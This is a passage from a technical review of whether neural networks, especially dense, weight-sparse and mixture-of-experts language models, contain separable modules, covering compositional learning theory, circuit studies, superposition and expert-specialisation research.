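where $D$ is the number of independent inputs, $L$ is the width of each input's range, $\Delta x^*$ is a distance over which the functions are nearly straight, and $\beta$ is a constant. If $L/\Delta x^*$ is 10, going from four inputs to eight takes 20,000 times as many examples. Their experiments showed the same exponential growth. A learner that knew the structure in advance could treat the task as $D$ small, separate problems and would need far less data.

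They tested that advantage by building the modules into the network before training. The task was to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples in which both inputs had the same sign. A network that first processed each input in its own module usually did just as well when the signs differed, while fully connected networks did much worse. In two or three runs out of 20, though, the modular network found a function that fitted all the training examples but was wrong elsewhere.

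The activity penalty produces modules by encouraging them, while the separate channels in the second experiment are engineered. These results don't show what either method would do in a language model, where subjects overlap much more.

### When training does recover the modules

More favourable evidence comes from Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*. They generated tasks with a "teacher" network whose weights are a combination of modules. In simplified form, with $M$ modules $\Theta_m$, the weights for a task are

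$$W(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m\,\Theta_m$$

where the numbers $z_m$ specify how much of each module the task uses. A "student" network then tries to learn the modules from the tasks. Schug and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a student that reaches zero training error must have learned the teacher's modules up to a linear transformation. If each training task combines only a few modules, the number of combinations the student has to see grows only in proportion to $M$. It can then handle any other combination. With 20 modules there are more than a million possible subsets, so this is an enormous saving.

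This is compatible with the exponential growth that Qian and colleagues found, because their networks were fully connected and had to discover which inputs belonged together. The proof assumes that the student has a suitable modular form from the start and sees unlimited examples of each combination of modules, so it counts combinations rather than examples. In experiments with limited data, Schug and colleagues also found that modular architectures learned to handle new combinations while monolithic ones did not.

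The qualification "up to a linear transformation" matters to anyone who wants to remove a module. If the teacher has modules $A$ and $B$, the student may learn $A+B$ and $A-B$ instead. It can still produce every combination of $A$ and $B$, but deleting either of its own modules would damage both skills. A network can therefore recombine its skills perfectly without having a separate part for each one.

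*Attention as a Hypernetwork* (2025), by some of the same researchers, reports that transformers can reuse what they have learned in a similar way. The researchers reinterpreted attention as a system in which a short internal code specifies the operation to perform. On new combinations of familiar sub-tasks, this code predicted which sub-tasks the network was carrying out. Attention may provide some of the routing that Csordás and colleagues found missing in standard networks. But a transformer was among the networks that used special weights for particular SCAN commands, so attention alone doesn't guarantee reuse.

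*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) extends this kind of theory to reasoning in language models. It gives sufficient conditions for training to recover skills and the rules for routing information between them, though ordinary training data may or may not meet these conditions. Unlike a memorised pattern of reasoning, which remains tied to the context in which the model learned it, a recovered skill can be used wherever its inputs are available.

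The results of Schug and colleagues depend on several conditions in the data. The tasks must be built from a limited set of reusable parts, and each task should use only a few of them. The examples must include enough different combinations of these parts, because no amount of data can separate two skills that always appear together. If every medical text in the training data were in English, and there were no other English text, the data would provide no basis for separating medicine from English.

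The learner also needs information about which examples belong to the same task. In these experiments, the examples are grouped by task, and the combination of modules stays fixed within each group. An ordinary MoE router gets no such grouping, but the document rule in Wang and colleagues' EMO provides a version of it. A document is only a rough substitute for a task, because a single medical paper may require statistics, chemistry and English grammar in one paragraph.

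## Do dense and weight-sparse language models contain separable parts?

A dense language model has no experts and no router, so any modules inside it must have formed during ordinary training. Different sentences activate different neurons. If some groups of neurons regularly activate together, those groups might be modules.

### Regrouping a dense model's neurons

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, looked for such groups in Google's T5 models, which use ReLU. In a version with 700 million weights, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the feed-forward neurons. The researchers divided each feed-forward layer into experts of 32 neurons. To decide which neurons belonged together, they ran training examples through the model and gave each pair of neurons, $n$ and $m$, a co-activation score:

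$$A_{nm} = \sum_x h_n(x)\,h_m(x)$$

Here $h_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, so the score grows only when both neurons are active. An algorithm then split the neurons into equal groups, keeping pairs with high scores together where possible. Reordering neurons doesn't change a layer's output, so the model's output didn't change when every expert was switched on. A small router learned to predict which experts would be most active on each input, and the model ran only those.

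The converted models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10–30% of the feed-forward weights for each input. The largest model, with three billion weights, kept nearly 98% on two of the three main tasks while using 10% of its neurons. The smallest needed 30–40% of its neurons for the same result.

A control experiment weakens the case that the dense models had been mixtures of experts all along. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the 700-million-weight model when it used 20% of its neurons. The "ideal" choice of experts used the true activations, which a router has to predict.

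| Grouping of neurons | Choice of experts | Sentiment | Logical inference | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | Trained router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Co-activation | Trained router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Random | Ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Co-activation | Ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |

Random groups of neurons did only one to four points worse than co-activation groups when a trained router chose the experts, and less than two points worse when the choice was ideal. Most of the saving therefore came from sparse activation itself. A model can skip most of its neurons on each input without having meaningful groups of them. The experts also had to remain available, because the next input might need different ones.

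The method is now mainly of historical interest. It depends on neurons that output exact zeros, and Szatkowski and colleagues note that such methods do not apply directly to modern language models. Even in T5, using only a quarter of the feed-forward weights made the model just 1.2 times as fast on a GPU.

### What the groups do

Some of the same researchers next asked whether the groups had functions (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*). They compared T5, regrouped as before, with a Switch Transformer that had 16 experts per MoE layer. They used 576 narrow tests: 529 on telling apart two senses of a word, 39 on recognising true facts of a particular type, and 8 on tasks such as judging sentiment. For each test, they found the 1% of neurons in each layer whose activity best predicted the right answer. They called an expert "functional" if it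 held significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance.

| Model and grouping | Functional for word senses | Functional for facts | Functional for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

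Random groups score surprisingly well on word senses because the same neurons tend to be good at many of those tests, so a group that includes a few of these neurons by chance scores well on many tests. The differences from random groups are much clearer for facts and tasks. Neurons with similar abilities cluster in both the dense and sparse models. But the clusters reflect broad kinds of ability, and the tests did not measure whether law and chemistry use different neurons.

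To test whether the groups mattered, the researchers added noise to the T5 experts that best predicted the answers on four classification datasets. Disturbing about 3% of the model's experts lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to roughly chance. Accuracy also fell on five datasets that the researchers had not used to choose the experts. These experts evidently matter for classification in general, so the result is weak evidence that each task has its own module.

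The effect was much smaller in the Switch Transformer. The researchers restricted its last four layers either to the functional experts for a task or to an equal number of other experts, then trained it further on the task. The average score was 74.5 with the functional experts, 72.8 with the other experts, and 73.2 with no restriction. Either the other experts could already do the task nearly as well, or they learned to during the extra training.

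### Removing skills from newer dense models

Later studies confirm that dense models specialise, but differ on how cleanly skills can be removed. *Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) found task-specific clusters of neurons in Mistral 7B, a dense language model, and in an image model. Clusters for related tasks overlapped to varying degrees. Some of the pattern also appeared in models with random weights, so training can't explain all of it.

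The recent result most favourable to separable parts comes from *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026). Removing the 10% of neurons most relevant to a target task reduced performance on it to nearly zero, while the model's answers on "distractor" tasks changed relatively little. Removing the least relevant neurons first did the most damage to the distractor tasks. This is close to a double dissociation, but the study measured damage to the distractor tasks by how similar the answers were to the original ones, and an answer can stay similar in wording yet become wrong.

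*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports that skills are often not perfectly localised in any set of components that can be pruned. Its experiments on an artificial task also suggest that when skills build on one another, a network may have to train on a wide range of data to learn a narrow skill, which makes some skills hard to isolate. The researchers then tried adding a penalty that moves a desired skill into prunable components while the model unlearns the rest. This encourages modularity, which would be unnecessary if ordinary training had already separated the skills. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, also used the groups in dense models, by fine-tuning the models as MoEs with no additional parameters.

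### Training with almost all weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code. They started with all the connections in place and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They applied the same limit to every weight matrix and usually allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others, so training favors keeping computations separate.

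They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between two ways to continue a line of code. A circuit consists of nodes, which are single neurons or channels, and the nonzero weights between them. An algorithm trains an on-off switch for each node, keeping the loss on the task low with as few nodes on as possible. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation. The result is the smallest circuit the algorithm can find that reaches a loss of 0.15.

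At any given loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Freezing a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

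1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later attention layer, the last token uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the value that gives its type. This value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Attention gives each token a weight proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. If the opening mark had a score of 8 and 50 other tokens each had a score of 0, the mark would get a weight of $e^8/(e^8+50)$, or about 0.98. The last token would then receive almost exactly the value the circuit needs.

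Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so if this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit describes how the model works.

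Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. At a fixed total size, more zeros gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because scattered zeros save so little work on chips. They think such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. The expense therefore discourages developers from using this kind of sparsity. The modularity also didn't arise on its own, since the researchers encouraged it by imposing zeros to untangle the network.

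### Why a small circuit is not yet a module

A circuit can be tiny and still share its nodes with others. Let $V$ be all the nodes of a model, $C_t$ the circuit for task $t$, and $L_t(S)$ the loss on that task when only the nodes in $S$ remain active. Gao and colleagues showed that $L_t(C_t)$ is low and that $L_t(V \setminus C_t)$ is high. For the circuit to be separable, every other task $s$ must also satisfy

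$$L_s(V \setminus C_t) \approx L_s(V)$$

If two 12-node circuits share three nodes, removing one circuit removes a quarter of the other. The quotation circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. Other tasks may rely on the connections these circuits don't use, and Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes they checked kept a single meaning across all the training text.

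Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim took up this question for individual weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), they removed one feed-forward weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, for example "after verbs of speaking". To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then did the reverse:

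$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{\Delta CE}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\neg f} - CE_0}{\Delta CE}$$

Here $CE_0$ is the normal loss and $\Delta CE$ is the increase when the weight is removed everywhere. $CE_f$ is the loss with the weight present only where the rule holds, and $CE_{\neg f}$ is the loss with it present only where the rule fails. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If keeping it only after verbs of speaking reduces the increase to 0.001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.009, the inverse is 0.1. A weight passed if recovery was at least 0.75, the inverse was at most 0.25, and the rule held in at most half of the text.

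In one of Gao and colleagues' models, 15.0% of the sampled nonzero weights reliably passed on text not used to write the rules. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, the rate was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. It was 0.4% for Pythia-70m, another small dense model. Sparse training clearly gives more weights a single, narrow function, and such weights should be easier to remove without side effects. Still, about 85% of the sampled weights failed even in the best model. Some may serve several purposes, and others may have effects too small to measure or too complicated for a short rule.

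Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested how removing nodes used for one task affects other tasks. They trained transformers with about 416 million weights, at several levels of weight sparsity, to predict steps in simple logical proofs. Some proofs needed one rule, such as combining "p" and "q" into "p and q", while others combined several rules. In a sparse model, they removed the nodes that belonged to the circuit for a combined proof but not to the circuits for its individual rules. Accuracy fell on the combined proofs but stayed mostly intact on the single-rule proofs.

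So a weight-sparse model can contain a part that is separable in one direction. Separability in the other direction is less likely, because a combined proof needs the individual rules. Sheng and Fu also warn that several circuits can preserve the same behaviour. For instance, whether a dense and a sparse model appeared to use the same attention heads depended heavily on how the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads. A circuit found by pruning may therefore be only one of several ways a model can do a task.

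It also seems to matter whether weights are set to zero during training or afterwards. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned image transformers that had already been trained. Their wiring became more modular, but the circuits for recognising particular classes of image got slightly larger when compared at equal accuracy in reproducing the model's behaviour. In the dense model, an average class circuit used 15.0% of the nodes. This doesn't settle what would happen in language models, but it is another case in which more modular wiring didn't produce simpler parts.

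### Why efficiency may favour entanglement

The trade-off that Gao and colleagues found may have a deeper cause than inefficient chips. In superposition, unrelated features share neurons, which lets a dense model store more features. If a model gave each feature its own neuron, most of its neurons would be inactive most of the time, but it would still have to compute them.

A very small network shows how large the advantage can be. It must pass on two features, $a$ and $b$, through a single number. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and if present has a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network could reserve the number for $a$ and always output zero for $b$. Its average squared error would then be $p/3$. Alternatively, it could store $a - b$ and read the features back with ReLU:

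$$\hat{a} = \text{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad \hat{b} = \text{ReLU}(b-a)$$

Errors occur only when both features are present, which happens with probability $p^2$, and the average squared error is $p^2/3$. If each feature is present 10% of the time, sharing cuts the error from 0.033 to 0.0033. If both are always present, sharing has no advantage.

In this example, sharing a neuron saves the most when the features never occur together, such as a term from organic chemistry and a term from French poetry. Deleting that neuron would damage both subjects, so the incentive to share makes it harder to divide a model by subject. Real features are not independent and real networks have other ways to store them, so the example doesn't show that networks must share neurons this way. A finding by Gao and colleagues points the same way, as training their sparse models on more text improved predictions but generally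 made the circuits larger.

### Does routing reduce superposition?

The argument is weaker for an MoE, which doesn't compute the experts it leaves out. It can keep neurons for rare features with little extra computation if the router selects them only when needed. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this on small networks that had to compress 100 artificial features and then reconstruct them. The dense network had 20 dimensions for storing the features. The MoEs had the same total, divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts, and used four or five dimensions per input.

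The researchers measured superposition as the number of features stored per dimension. The dense network had the most, and the number fell towards one as experts were added. Features in different experts also can't interfere with one another when only one expert runs. But with total size fixed, the more entangled dense network reconstructed the features more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

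That comparison gives the dense network four or five times as many active dimensions. In still smaller networks with two or three features, Chaudhari and colleagues instead held the number of active dimensions constant, and adding experts lowered the average error. So whether efficiency favours entanglement depends on which resource is scarce. Large MoE models use extra memory to save computation, so they should need superposition less than dense models do.

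But less superposition doesn't make each expert a specialist. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks with ten experts each from ordinary random weights. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 stored no feature cleanly, 387 stored one and 152 stored two or more. Experts stored only important features cleanly, and when all features were equally important, they stored all of them in superposition. A little engineering helped, as starting the router with particular features assigned to each expert reduced the number of experts with no clean feature from 461 to 335.

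Clean features need not be separable either. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a theoretical MoE that avoids superposition by having one expert for every combination of features that can occur together. If there were 100 features and five were present at a time, it would need about 75 million experts. Each feature would appear in nearly 3.8 million experts, so removing it would mean editing all of them, even though no expert mixes its features.

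Some evidence suggests that the reduction in superposition extends to real language models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tried to detect concepts from the activity of a few neurons. In MoE models, one neuron was often nearly as good as a larger group, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. This makes experts easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that each one has a single function. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes "superposed specialisation" in the routing itself.

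## Do the experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models specialise by subject?

Researchers largely agree that the experts in a trained MoE differ from one another, but disagree about whether the differences follow the topic of a text, its individual words or something in between.

### Early reports

The experts described in 2017 seemed easy to interpret. Shazeer's example, an expert for words about cylindrical objects, had a clear theme, though one much narrower than a subject. Reports on later open-weight models disagreed about whether experts specialise by subject. Mistral's Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer and runs two for each token, showed little division by topic. OpenMoE (2024) reported that routing depended on the token's identity and little on context. OLMoE found that text from different domains activated noticeably different groups of experts, although individual experts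 still served several domains.

Some of this disagreement may come from differences in training. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suspect that Mixtral's experts are alike because of sparse upcycling, a shortcut in which the experts start as copies of a trained dense model's feed-forward layers. They attribute OpenMoE's result to too little training. To check whether context affects which experts a token uses, they ran an everyday text and computer code, both containing the token "apple", through OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The two uses shared most of their experts in the first layer but fewer in later ones.

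Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested whether routing depends on a word's meaning as well as its spelling in models with more than 100 billion parameters. They compared sentences that used a word such as "cell" in the same sense with sentences that used it in different senses. They also kept a sentence fixed and replaced one word with another of similar or different meaning. In both experiments, the overlap between the experts selected depended on meaning, and the effect was statistically significant. This rules out routing by token identity alone in these models. But a statistically significant effect can be small, and telling two senses of a word apart falls well short of dividing text by subject.

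### One committee for every subject

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to subject specialisation. The researchers ran three MoE models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and looked at groups of experts instead of single ones. A small group, which they called the "Standing Committee", received most of the routing in every domain, even in models that already had shared experts. Its members seemed to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while the experts outside it held knowledge of particular subjects.

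The finding is compatible with subject experts, but only if they receive a minority of the routing. If the committee takes 60% of the routing, chemistry and history questions share at least 60% of their routing, even if all the other experts they use are different.

The choice of test may also have enlarged the committee. Exam questions have much the same format in every subject, a short question followed by a few options, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point out that MMLU inputs are under 100 tokens long. Load balancing evens out the use of experts over the training text, so an expert can be used on every exam question if it is unused on novels or code. Some committee members may therefore specialise in exam questions.

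Wang, Xu and colleagues also suggest that load-balancing losses work against the way models naturally develop, because training seems to favour a central group of experts. Models trained without balancing do tend towards such a group, but this tendency can lead to routing collapse, which leaves most experts useless. A study of finished models can't show how much concentration would be best.

### What a linear router can see

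Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the router's mathematics. Let $h_i$ be the hidden state of token $i$, meaning the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the router, and let $P$ be the router's weight matrix. The expert scores of two tokens, $Ph_i$ and $Ph_j$, then satisfy

$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| = \|P(h_i - h_j)\| \le \|P\|\,\|h_i - h_j\|$$

where $\|P\|$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any list of numbers. Suppose it is 2 and the two hidden states are 0.01 apart. No expert's score can then differ by more than 0.02 between the tokens. If the last expert chosen for one token leads the first one left out by more than 0.04, the other token must get the same experts. They proved a tighter version of this limit, which counts mainly the directions in which real hidden states vary most, and the measurements from five models fitted it.

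Tokens with very different hidden states can still go to the same experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router turns the 2,048 numbers in a hidden state into 128 scores, so hidden states can differ in at least 1,920 independent directions without affecting routing. In the measurements, tokens with very different hidden states sometimes had similar scores and sometimes had different ones. The paper's abstract therefore goes too far in calling similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, since they are sufficient but not necessary.

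A linear router can separate mathematics from news only if the model already represents them differently. The researchers compared 100 passages of web text with 100 of mathematical text. Passages with similar hidden states used similar experts, and pairs from the same collection had more similar hidden states than pairs from different collections. The researchers argue that this explains why earlier reports found experts that preferred particular subjects.

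But explaining how subject preferences arise is not evidence against them. Experts in earlier layers also help produce the hidden states, and training changes a router and its experts together, as Ahrac and colleagues showed. Geometry is therefore a useful description of what the router does at one layer, but it isn't an independent cause of specialisation.

The same paper shows how load balancing limits what the router can use. Suppose that every hidden state consists of a part $\mu$ common to all tokens and a part $\xi_i$ of its own, so that $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$. With $N$ tokens and $E$ experts, a simplified balancing penalty is

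$$L_{\text{bal}} = \Big\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{softmax}(Ph_i) - \frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1} \Big\|^2$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick proved that a router close to the minimum must give nearly the same value to every expert in $P\mu$. With three experts, a common part that added 2, 0 and 0 to every token's scores would favour the first expert for all of them. If it added 1 to each score, nothing would change, because only the differences between scores affect the choice. The penalty therefore teaches the router to ignore whatever all tokens have in common. In a small batch, the tokens may also have a topic in common, and it changes from batch to batch, which could explain why Qiu and colleagues saw specialisation disappear under small-batch balancing.

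The proof assumes small router scores, and the evidence from real models is suggestive at best. In gpt-oss-20b, which has a load-balancing loss, hidden states became more alike in deeper layers, but the direction they shared had little effect on the router. The router in Trinity Mini, which balances its experts without such a loss, showed no sign of this insensitivity. But Trinity Mini's hidden states did not become more alike with depth, and its developers used a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

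### What the 60% overlap means

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also asked whether two solutions to the same problem use the same experts. They took 30 questions from a 2025 mathematics competition and solutions that 60 reasoning models had written, and recorded which experts these texts activated in three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. They measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in at least one. Two sets of 40 experts with 30 in common would overlap by 30/50, or 60%.

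Routing overlapped by about 60% between different models' solutions to the same question, and by about as much between one model's solutions to different questions. It overlapped far more between one model's repeated solutions to the same question. So the way a model writes appears to affect routing as much as the question does.

This is weaker evidence against subject specialisation than it sounds. Every question was about mathematics, so the experiment can't show whether mathematics and law use different experts. The researchers also changed either the model or the question, never both at once. If the overlap between different models on different questions were only 40%, for example, the question would clearly matter as well.

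Two further experiments show that the answer can depend on which part of a text researchers examine. Ling-mini used nearly the same experts to read both prompts in a pair. Once it began to write, the experts it used stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which pairs would diverge.

In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated the same experts while the model read them, but increasingly different ones as it wrote its answer. The researchers suspect that the overlap during reading comes from the fixed format of gpt-oss's answers, because the late layers are already preparing the same opening words. ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, showed no comparable effect. A study that records routing only on short exam questions could therefore miss differences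 that appear later.

### Small jobs instead of subjects

*The Expert Strikes Back* proposes a middle position, in which experts are "fine-grained task experts". The paper used a language model to describe each expert from the 20 passages in which the expert had its largest effect. It measured this effect as the size of the expert's output multiplied by its routing weight, because an expert can receive a token and contribute almost nothing. A second language model then used the description to distinguish passages that activated the expert from those that activated other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

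The descriptions covered several kinds of job:

- An expert in an early layer of OLMoE continues the names of chemicals, as after "-amine".
- A middle-layer expert in ERNIE-4.5 completes phrases after words such as "and" or "or".
- Another OLMoE expert works mostly on patents and legal documents, which is close to a subject.
- An expert in OLMoE's last layers closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas.
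- One in Qwen3 deals with Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

Both sides could find support in the same model. The bracket expert, for example, is used mainly on scientific text, so a count by domain would make it look like a science expert, although its function has nothing to do with science.

To test the descriptions, the researchers chose 30 OLMoE experts and wrote 20 new sentences to suit each. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the word it was supposed to promote. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts per token, so this mostly means that the router chose the expert. That would happen 12.5% of the time by chance, so the descriptions clearly predict routing. The control, which used sentences written for other experts, is less informative. The router left an expert out 80% of the time on these sentences, but it would do so 87.5% of the time under even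 routing.

The study's main numerical argument against broad subject experts also needs careful interpretation. The researchers sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups, and measured how far each expert's mix of groups differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10. Part of this increase comes from the measure, because merging groups can only hide differences, so finer divisions tend to give higher scores whatever the experts do. For example, if an expert handles code and prose in the usual proportions but all its code tokens are brackets, only a fine division will reveal the difference.

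*RouterInterp* questions whether one description is enough for an expert. A model processes far more kinds of content than it has experts, so each expert must handle several. These could be related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, or unrelated, which the paper calls superposed specialisation. The paper predicts superposed specialisation because unrelated features can share an expert as easily as they share a neuron, and because balancing load within small batches spreads related tokens across experts.

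The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large collection. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted all such features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its features would fall into one group. If they were random, the expected number of groups would be

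$$50\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right] \approx 16.6$$

The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, about a third of the way from the value expected by chance to the value for a single subject. Experts also received text from the datasets that make up the Pile in close to the same proportions as in the whole collection. The researchers assigned each feature to at most one expert, so two experts that both handled medicine could not both be assigned its most typical features. This may have made experts look more mixed than they are.

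The two studies reach different conclusions, but the results of both would fit an expert with one prominent job and a dozen unrelated minor ones. *The Expert Strikes Back* based its descriptions on the passages where an expert had the most effect, which may reveal its main job and hide the lesser ones. *RouterInterp* deliberately collected 20 separate reasons for choosing the expert.

More training is also unlikely to divide the experts more clearly by subject. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* measured specialisation by meaning, again with sparse autoencoders, and found that it doesn't rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models improve. The paper suggests that there is a best level of specialisation. If so, better models won't necessarily have more clearly divided experts.

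### Does sparse routing cause the differences?

Most of these studies describe finished models, and none shows what the experts would look like without sparse routing. *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to testing this, in a small experiment on a three-layer transformer with eight experts per layer. One version ran the best two experts for each token, and the other ran all eight and weighted their outputs.

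For each expert, Liu found the five main directions of variation in the hidden states it received, with each state multiplied by its routing weight. Two experts' sets of directions differ by five angles, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_5$, which give a distance

$$d = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2 + \theta_3^2 + \theta_4^2 + \theta_5^2}$$

The largest possible distance is about 3.51, when all five angles are right angles. The average was 2.463 with sparse routing and 0.480 with all experts running. If the five angles were equal, each would be 63 degrees in the first case and 12 degrees in the second. Experts under sparse routing also responded less similarly to small changes in their input.

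This gives only weak support to the forecast's second premise, that sparse use makes parts differ. When every expert runs on every token, all the experts receive the same hidden states and only the weights vary, so the distance is likely to be small however different the experts are internally. The paper also gives two inconsistent accounts of its method. In one, the experts' weights stayed fixed while the routing changed, and in the other, the two models were trained separately. The experiment did not test whether the experts specialise by subject.

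Liu's measurements of Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE have a similar limitation. The experts' average responses to small changes were almost unrelated, with similarities between 0 and 0.085 on a scale where identical experts would score 1. These scores rule out near-copies, but they don't show that the experts have learned distinct jobs, because two large matrices of random numbers would also score close to zero.

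### Paths through the layers

A token passes through dozens of layers, and the sequence of experts it uses may have a clearer meaning than any single expert. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) splits each hidden state into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that doesn't. In six MoE designs, the second part held most of the information about language, position and token identity. The first part reflected a more abstract function, which changed from layer to layer.

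The researchers then grouped about ten million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens by their paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word "grasa" (fat), and another contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. A colon took different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a data type in computer code.

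It is not very surprising that paths have clear meanings. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts, so even if a path is defined by only the top expert in each of the nine layers, there are $32^9$ possible paths, or about 35 trillion. Tokens that take the same path share a top expert in all nine layers, so they are bound to have a lot in common. A path is also a poor candidate for a separable part, because every expert on it belongs to many other paths.

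To test whether paths influence what a model writes, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, forced tokens onto chosen paths in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For tokens typical of a concept, they found the expert that the router in each layer most often ranked first, and added a constant to that expert's score. The router still chose the other seven experts. As a control, they did the same with one random expert per layer.

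Forcing a colon from computer code onto the path for clock times made the model write strings of digits. Digits made up 79% of the output, compared with 9% normally and 2% on a random path. Topic paths had much less effect. A path built from Chinese religious words made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but only raised their total probability from 0.1% to 0.8%, and the text hardly changed. The difference is probably because one digit makes another more likely, so the path only has to be forced briefly. Forcing only the first four tokens still produced 60% digits.

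Of the nine topics, forcing a topic's path had a strong effect for religion and money, a weak effect for law, and an unreliable effect for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time. Forcing the path for nature made nature words less likely and religious words more likely. If the model had a route for each subject, medicine and law should have been among the easiest cases.

The method also sets the chosen expert's weight abnormally high, at about 0.96, when a top-ranked expert normally has about 0.42. The religion path still more than tripled the probability of religious words at the normal weight, so the high weight wasn't the only cause of the effect. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, the religion path had no effect.

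### Neurons inside mixed experts

A division by subject could also be hidden inside the experts. If each expert contains some neurons for mathematics and others for medicine, counting which experts a text uses will blur the two subjects. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in six MoE models. They used nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had a free-text group and a multiple-choice group, and code had only a free-text group.

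They scored how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output. For neuron $i$ of expert $e$, on text $D$, the score is

$$I_i^e(D) = \Big(\sum_{t \in D} \big[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2} \,\big\|w_i^e\big\|$$

Here $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $p^e(t)$ is the expert's routing weight, and $\|w_i^e\|$ is the size of the neuron's outgoing weights. The routing weight is zero when the router doesn't select the expert. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the expert runs on two of them with routing weights of 0.5 and 0.2. If the neuron's activations on those two tokens are 2 and 1, and its outgoing weights have size 3, its score is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.2^2} \times 3$, or about 3.06. A neuron can score highly because it responds strongly, because its expert runs often, or because its outgoing weights are large.

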